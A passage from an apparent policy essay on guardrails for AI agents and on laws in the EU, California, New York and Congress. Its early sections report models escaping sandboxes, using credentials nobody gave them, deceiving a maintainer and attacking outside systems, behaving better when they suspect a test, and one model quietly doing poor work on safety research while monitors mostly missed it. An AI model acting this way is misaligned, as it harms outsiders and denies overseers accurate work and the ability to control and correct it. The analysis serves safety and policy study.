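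Finally, the harm has to lie in the action, not in the content it carries. Submitting a repair is the same action whether the code is sound or malicious. Amer and colleagues prove that when the violation is delivering a forbidden text, the monitor has the same problem as a text filter. The company still needs the colleague to read the code, just as the open-source project needed its maintainer.

Even with these conditions, the theorem is a good reason to prioritize limits on network access, credentials and tools over attempts to judge an agent's intentions. An agent that can connect to only three addresses cannot reach a stranger's computer. If its login works for only one project, it cannot use that login to change another, and without an email tool it has one fewer way to deceive people. Ordinary software has enforced restrictions like these for decades. Several layers are safer than one,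 since an agent may find login details that nobody gave it, as Mythos 5 did.

Limiting an agent to a list of permitted actions makes it less useful. Five actions may be enough to repair a program, but an assistant that plans a business trip needs to visit websites nobody listed in advance. The institute had allowed internet access partly so that its agents could download the tools they needed. A company can send unlisted actions to a person for approval, although someone who approves hundreds a day may stop reading them.

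Anthropic has added a classifier for cases that a list does not cover. According to the radio station WDEZ, it looks for a model that is trying to escape a test environment or has unexpectedly gained internet access, then blocks the action before it runs and ends the task. The classifier acts at the same point as the monitor in the theorem, but it relies on judgement rather than a list, so it can be wrong.

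### Better results and reasons to doubt them

Newer models go outside their sandboxes much less often in tests. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and counted how often each model used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3%.

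The rates depend heavily on the test. Mythos 5.1 almost never attacked outsiders in the British simulations, but it took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time in Anthropic's replica of its own incident. Mythos 5 did so about 80% of the time in the same replica. Both tests show a large improvement, but neither gives a rate a customer could expect in practice.

Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of the British runs. Later Anthropic models did so much more often, and Mythos 5.2 does so more than other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes Mythos 5.2's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

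Suspicion of being tested could by itself explain why Mythos 5.2 left the sandbox less often than Mythos 5. Suppose Mythos 5.2 never leaves when it suspects a test but otherwise leaves as often as Mythos 5, in 39% of scenarios. If it suspected a test in 92% of scenarios, it would leave the sandbox in 3.1% of all scenarios (8% of 39%), the rate that Anthropic measured, without being any safer in real use. Nobody has shown that this is the explanation. Anthropic also found that additional alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, which suggests that at least part of the improvement is real. OpenAI similarly acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

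An agent can also fail its user without doing anything forbidden. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. On matched programming tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

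The model's weaker performance coincided with ethical doubts in its reasoning. Some of the tasks were unpleasant, such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. The company could have responded to a refusal, but poor work that looks sincere can lead researchers to abandon a good idea. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, as Kovacs (2026) also reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*. Limits on network access or tools would not have helped, because the model took only permitted actions and did them badly.

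In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute warned in *Loss of oversight* that AI systems may become harder to audit and monitor, and in December it reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that this was happening with frontier models.

### Models used only inside companies

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the strongest can be released safely. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

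Keeping a model off the market prevents customers from misusing it, but it does not stop the model from exceeding its instructions. Anthropic made this point in its response to Axios, and two of the summer's incidents support it. An unreleased OpenAI model took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and an unreleased Anthropic model broke into outside accounts. Classifiers on a public product, account bans and customer vetting do not restrict a model that only the company's own staff and agents use. Such a model may also have more access than any customer's agent, because developers increasingly use AI to write their code and run their experiments.

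OpenAI therefore needs separate guardrails for its internal models. It put new controls on one such model and then gradually gave it back to staff. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the company made the first version of the controls deliberately strict and later adjusted them to interrupt people less. It had seen no serious attempt to get around the controls in the several weeks since it resumed limited use. OpenAI argues that gradual deployment revealed gaps that tests had missed. This is a sensible way to find faults in a model that makes occasional mistakes, but it would be much riskier with a model that could do serious damage the first time a control failed.

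Outsiders see little of this work. The UK AI Security Institute has attacked some companies' internal monitors to find weaknesses, and published early lessons in July. In October, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that risks now emerge earlier, during development itself. The institute offered to help companies agree on better practices but did not seek to make them compulsory. Anthropic has given METR, the independent testing organisation, access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks to investigate the company's four incidents. METR is examining failures that have already happened, whereas the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes could examine an internal model while the company is still deciding how much access to give the model.

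## Laws that require guardrails

METR can read Anthropic's transcripts only because Anthropic agreed, and most of the guardrails developers now use are voluntary too. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require the largest developers to manage the worst risks of their models, and members of Congress have proposed going further. The effect of such a law depends largely on how legislators word the duty, because the wording determines what an inspector can check.

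### Three ways to write the duty

A law can forbid a particular output, require a model to withstand a certain level of attack, or require the developer to write a safety plan and follow it. The table gives an invented example of each.

| Duty | Sample rule | How an inspector would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden output | A model must never give instructions for making a nerve agent. | Try to get the instructions. One success proves a violation. |
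| Measured resistance | Outside experts with automated tools must fail to find a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons in 300 hours. | Hire the experts and run the test. |
| The developer's own plan | A developer must publish a plan to keep its models from helping with chemical weapons, and must follow it. | Read the plan and compare it with the developer's records. |

A ban on certain outputs is easy to understand, but no inspector could confirm that a provider complied. Since people can get around almost every filter, nearly every provider would be breaking the law, and officials could choose which ones to punish. Broad bans also raise problems under the US Constitution. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, note that federal courts blocked laws in Hawaii and California against deceptive AI-generated election material because they could have deterred parody and satire.

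A resistance test gives a clear result, but that result depends partly on luck. Suppose experts need an average of 600 hours to find a universal jailbreak for one model and 100 hours for another, and their chance of success on each model stays constant from hour to hour. The stronger model would pass a 300-hour test 61% of the time (e⁻⁰·⁵) and the weaker one 5% of the time (e⁻³). The test separates the two fairly well, but the stronger model would still fail about four times in ten. The rule would have to limit retests, or a developer could repeat the test until its model passed.

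A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes close to this approach. It would require developers of the largest models to submit to government tests, including attacks at least as strong as real jailbreaks, and would fine developers that refused at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. But officials need agreed methods before they can set a pass mark. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the main requirements in OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods "that do not yet exist". FAR.AI's Minimal Standard has since provided part of what was missing.

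Inspectors don't need an agreed test to check whether a developer followed its own plan, which helps explain why legislators have mostly chosen this approach. However, the check shows only whether the developer followed the plan, and the plan may be poor.

### The laws in Europe, California and New York

The EU AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and apply their main duties only to developers with large revenues.

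| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with over $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same as California |
| Main duties | Test models, including by attacking them; assess and reduce systemic risks; secure the model | Publish and follow a safety plan; publish a report with each new model | Publish and follow a safety plan |
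| Reporting of serious incidents | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Enforcement in December 2026 | The European Commission has had the power to fine since 2 August | In force since 1 January; the attorney general can sue | Begins on 1 January 2027 |

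For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine is $1.5 billion, while California's is $1 million, or about ten minutes of revenue. The American laws therefore rely more on publicity and the trouble a lawsuit would cause than on the fine.

The EU published a Code of Practice in July 2025 that sets out one way to meet the Act's duties. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the signatory defines levels of danger and states which it considers acceptable. It then explains in a report to the Commission's AI Office why a new model stays within the acceptable levels. In many cases it must also bring in outside evaluators.

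Under the chapter, guardrails should withstand jailbreaks and retraining, taking into account how the company releases the model. The chapter sets no threshold, such as a number of hours or a success rate, so the company proposes the standard and the AI Office decides whether to accept it. The retraining provision matters for open-weight models, whose makers lose their usual exemption from some of the Act's duties if the model poses a systemic risk.

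Signing the Code is voluntary. Leading American developers signed, as OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* mentions, but Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, order the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. So it can, in principle, reject a plan that a company has followed perfectly. It has had these powers for only four months, and providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so it is too early to judge what the law can do.

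California's law comes closer to requiring only a plan. A large developer must explain how it assesses catastrophic risks, what it does to reduce them, how it protects its model weights and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally. It may not make false or misleading statements about those risks or about whether it is following the plan. A risk counts as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, so the harms to distressed users fall under other laws.

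An early complaint under SB 53 shows how hard such a plan can be to enforce when the company that wrote it is also best placed to say what it was meant to require. Fortune reported in February 2026 that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without precautions that OpenAI's own plan required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the precautions applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods.

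The bill New York's legislature originally passed would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to drop that ban and bring the bill much closer to California's law. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

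### The case for leashes

In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), the law professor Cary Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum argue that a planning duty is usually better than a fixed legal rule that prescribes a design or a result. They use "guardrail" narrowly, to mean such a fixed rule, and call a duty to manage risk continuously a "leash". A company on a leash would still install filters and other technical guardrails, but the law would not specify which ones.

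They first argue that AI tools differ in how they work and what people use them for, and that both change quickly. A highway engineer, by contrast, can put a barrier beside a cliff because the road and the cliff stay where they are. A regulator also knows less about a model than its developer does, so a fixed rule may miss its target. For example, a law might forbid developers to use racial data in a hiring tool. The tool could still discriminate by using postcodes, which often correlate with race, and the developer might no longer have the data it needs to detect this.

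The alternative is management-based regulation, which governments already use for food safety and chemical plants. The company has to identify what could go wrong, write procedures to prevent it, check whether they work, revise them, and keep records that regulators or outside auditors can inspect. Coglianese and Crum apply this to a self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not identify her as a pedestrian. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night.

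There is some evidence that management-based regulation works. Coglianese and Crum cite research that found lower levels of toxic air pollution in states that made factories plan how to prevent it, and fewer foodborne illnesses after food companies had to adopt safety plans. Customers soon get sick if a food company's plan is bad, but a developer with a bad plan for preventing a pandemic could go years without a visible failure, so neither the developer nor the regulator would learn that the plan was bad. Reports of near misses, such as the agents' attacks in the summer of 2026, are the closest substitute for visible failures, which makes the duty to report incidents one of the most useful parts of these laws.

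Coglianese and Crum accept that a law might set some fixed rules, such as requiring a chatbot to mention a crisis hotline when a user asks how to harm themselves, because the risk and the response are both well defined. They are more sceptical of uniform performance tests for general-purpose models, because people use these models in too many ways. That is a good objection to a single test of whether a model is safe, but it applies less to tests of jailbreak resistance in a few named domains, where FAR.AI ran one test on four companies' models. A law could combine a general duty to manage risk with a minimum level of jailbreak resistance for weapons and cyberattacks.

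### Who sets the bar

The usual objection to planning duties is that companies set their own standards. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, complained in November that "the companies write their own rules" while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

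A law that requires developers to follow their own safety plans can penalise the more careful company. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model if experts can find a universal jailbreak in under 100 hours, and another promises to "take reasonable steps against misuse". If experts find such a jailbreak for each model in 90 hours and both companies release them anyway, only the first has clearly violated its plan, so its lawyers will probably recommend vaguer language next time.

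A company can also weaken its safety commitments later. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train a more capable model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate, TIME reported. SB 53 lets a developer make a major change to its plan as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Publicity puts some pressure on companies, since Anthropic had to defend its decision, but no official could have blocked the change.

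Coglianese and Crum recognise part of this problem, warning that companies may "go through the motions" and produce plans nobody uses. They conclude that audits are essential, and suggest that a developer with a bad record should face a stronger leash, possibly including a regulator's approval of its plan. But an audit that only checks whether a company follows its plan would leave a weak plan in place, so someone outside the company also has to judge whether the plan is good enough.

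Congress has considered two ways to do this. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have allowed the Commerce Secretary to set minimum standards for developers' plans (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026)). Their FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would also license independent verification organisations to decide whether each very large developer's plan is adequate. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers this to writing technical standards into law because the verifiers can change what they expect as models and methods improve.

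It is unclear whether enough competent verifiers exist. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends licensing partly as a way to create them. It says the best independent testers are a few small groups that depend on whatever access companies grant, and it expects licences to attract money and talent. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* also finds that there is no real market for this work yet, but concludes that government should do the testing until one develops.

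The second view seems safer at the start. If developers can choose their verifier, a new firm that needs customers has a reason to be lenient. Trahan and Obernolte anticipated this. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that their bill orders a yearly government report on whether auditors remain independent of the companies they audit. Another post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the bill leaves conflict-of-interest rules to an office it creates in a single line of its definitions.

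Government testing would need much more money. CAISI, the federal testing body, has a budget of $15 million, which Third Way considers too small to assess models systematically (*Check Before Launch*). As a rough illustration, placing five evaluators in each of six companies at $300,000 a person would cost $9 million a year, not counting computing power or tests of other companies' models.

### The bills before Congress

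By early December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte's formal support. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Jacobs, the Democrat Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy had released a draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

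On 16 October, Politico published a leaked fourth text, a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress.

| Proposal | Who tests models and their guardrails | Who can block a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
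| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | The federal government | Stronger ones survive |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The federal regulator, by refusing approval before release | Stronger ones survive |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary | Stronger ones survive |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Evaluators who need no licence | A court, if the government shows an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides some |

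Anthropic had no chance to contest the withdrawal of Fable 5 beforehand, which shows why the power to block a model needs careful wording. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model in an emergency before the developer could contest the order. But the developer could then demand a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and the developer could go to court afterwards (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026)). Federal officials would have no other way to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. A company that defied an order could pay up to $10 million per violation per day.

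Anthropic's bill would have required officials to persuade a judge before blocking anything. They would probably have lost on the public evidence about Amazon's bypass. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a rule. The rule would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but it would be too slow if a model were already helping someone attack a power grid. Acting first and holding a hearing within days, as the July FRONTIER Act proposed, seems a better compromise.

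The MONITOR Act would amount to licensing, which, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI publicly supported in 2023. OpenAI now backs the FRONTIER Act's outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Requiring approval before release lets officials demand better guardrails while no customers depend on the model. It cannot cover what people discover after release, such as Amazon's bypass of Fable 5, so a licensing law also needs a procedure for models already in use.

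The draft SAFE AI Act would regulate companies' internal activities the most. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before it sold them. Testing before internal use would cover systems like the unreleased OpenAI model that helped attack Hugging Face, which a review before public release would miss. The Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. It would also let CAISI require companies to limit "the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Amodei asked for much the same in his November essay.

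Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it passed, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Congress passed it in January 2027, companies would have until mid-2028 to meet most of its requirements. By then, downloadable models will probably be much more capable than the strongest models on sale today.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, but the president can still veto a bill, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor.

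The administration already decides whether some models can be released, without a statute and even though the June executive order made its reviews voluntary. The Center for American Progress cites an 8 July Axios report that officials had given OpenAI "the green light" to launch GPT-5.6 broadly. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that officials regularly hold back models "based on unspecified criteria". In August, senators asked which legal powers the administration intended to use and which officials made the decisions (Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026)). The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

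### Whether federal law should override the states

The longest fight in Congress has been over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have preempted state laws for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could have displaced three states' laws on frontier developers.

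Supporters of preemption want one set of rules. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as an alternative to "a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, by a count Curl and Rozenshtein cite. But these totals include laws on everything from fake pornography to hiring software, so they overstate the problem for frontier developers. Only three states have passed safety laws specifically for the most advanced models, and New York deliberately copied much of California's, so a developer can meet both with nearly the same plan.

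A more serious argument is about democracy. A developer cannot easily train one model for California and another for Texas, so it will tend to follow the strictest state's law everywhere. Californian legislators then set the rules for people who never voted for them. European Union laws have the same effect, and Congress cannot override them.

Opponents reply that Congress has mostly failed to act and that states have filled the gap. Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the June draft the best federal framework proposed by then but thinks its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. Some conservatives also object, including Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, who calls preemption a "non-starter" in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

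The emerging compromise is a federal minimum. The July FRONTIER Act would still have barred states from imposing new catastrophic-risk duties on developers, but none of the three December proposals overrides stronger state laws. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy wants to leave room for Utah. Anthropic's leaked bill was an exception, though the company told The Next Web that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change.

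A federal minimum is a sensible choice while nobody knows which rules work. If New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports produces better information than California's 15 days, Congress can adopt it. A uniform rule would make such comparisons impossible and might keep a mistake in law for years.

### The Federal Trade Commission's probe

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, is investigating AI companies without a new law. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation it began in the summer, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, guardrails and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands,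 according to Axios.

The commission is using its long-standing power over unfair or deceptive business practices. It can compare a company's published safety promises with what the company did, much as California does with safety plans. If a company advertises that its agents cannot leave a sandbox and knows that they have, the claim may be deceptive even though no law requires a sandbox. The power over unfair practices can also apply to a company that promised nothing but exposed consumers to substantial harm they could not reasonably avoid.

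This approach has two weaknesses. The commission usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Consumer law also fits some of the harms badly, because the maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive was not Anthropic's customer and had probably never read its promises. Still, an order can last for many years and require regular outside assessments, so it could constrain a single company. Anthropic has said the probe could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. The commission has not announced any findings against either company.

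### The Paris Call and the talks between Trump and Xi

International statements have so far committed governments to very little. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The text has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and each signatory can decide when testing is appropriate. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

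Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and according to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

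The most practical result came earlier, when the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents after a summit in September, according to Axios. If an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other, officials could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. The channel does not oblige either country to require guardrails.
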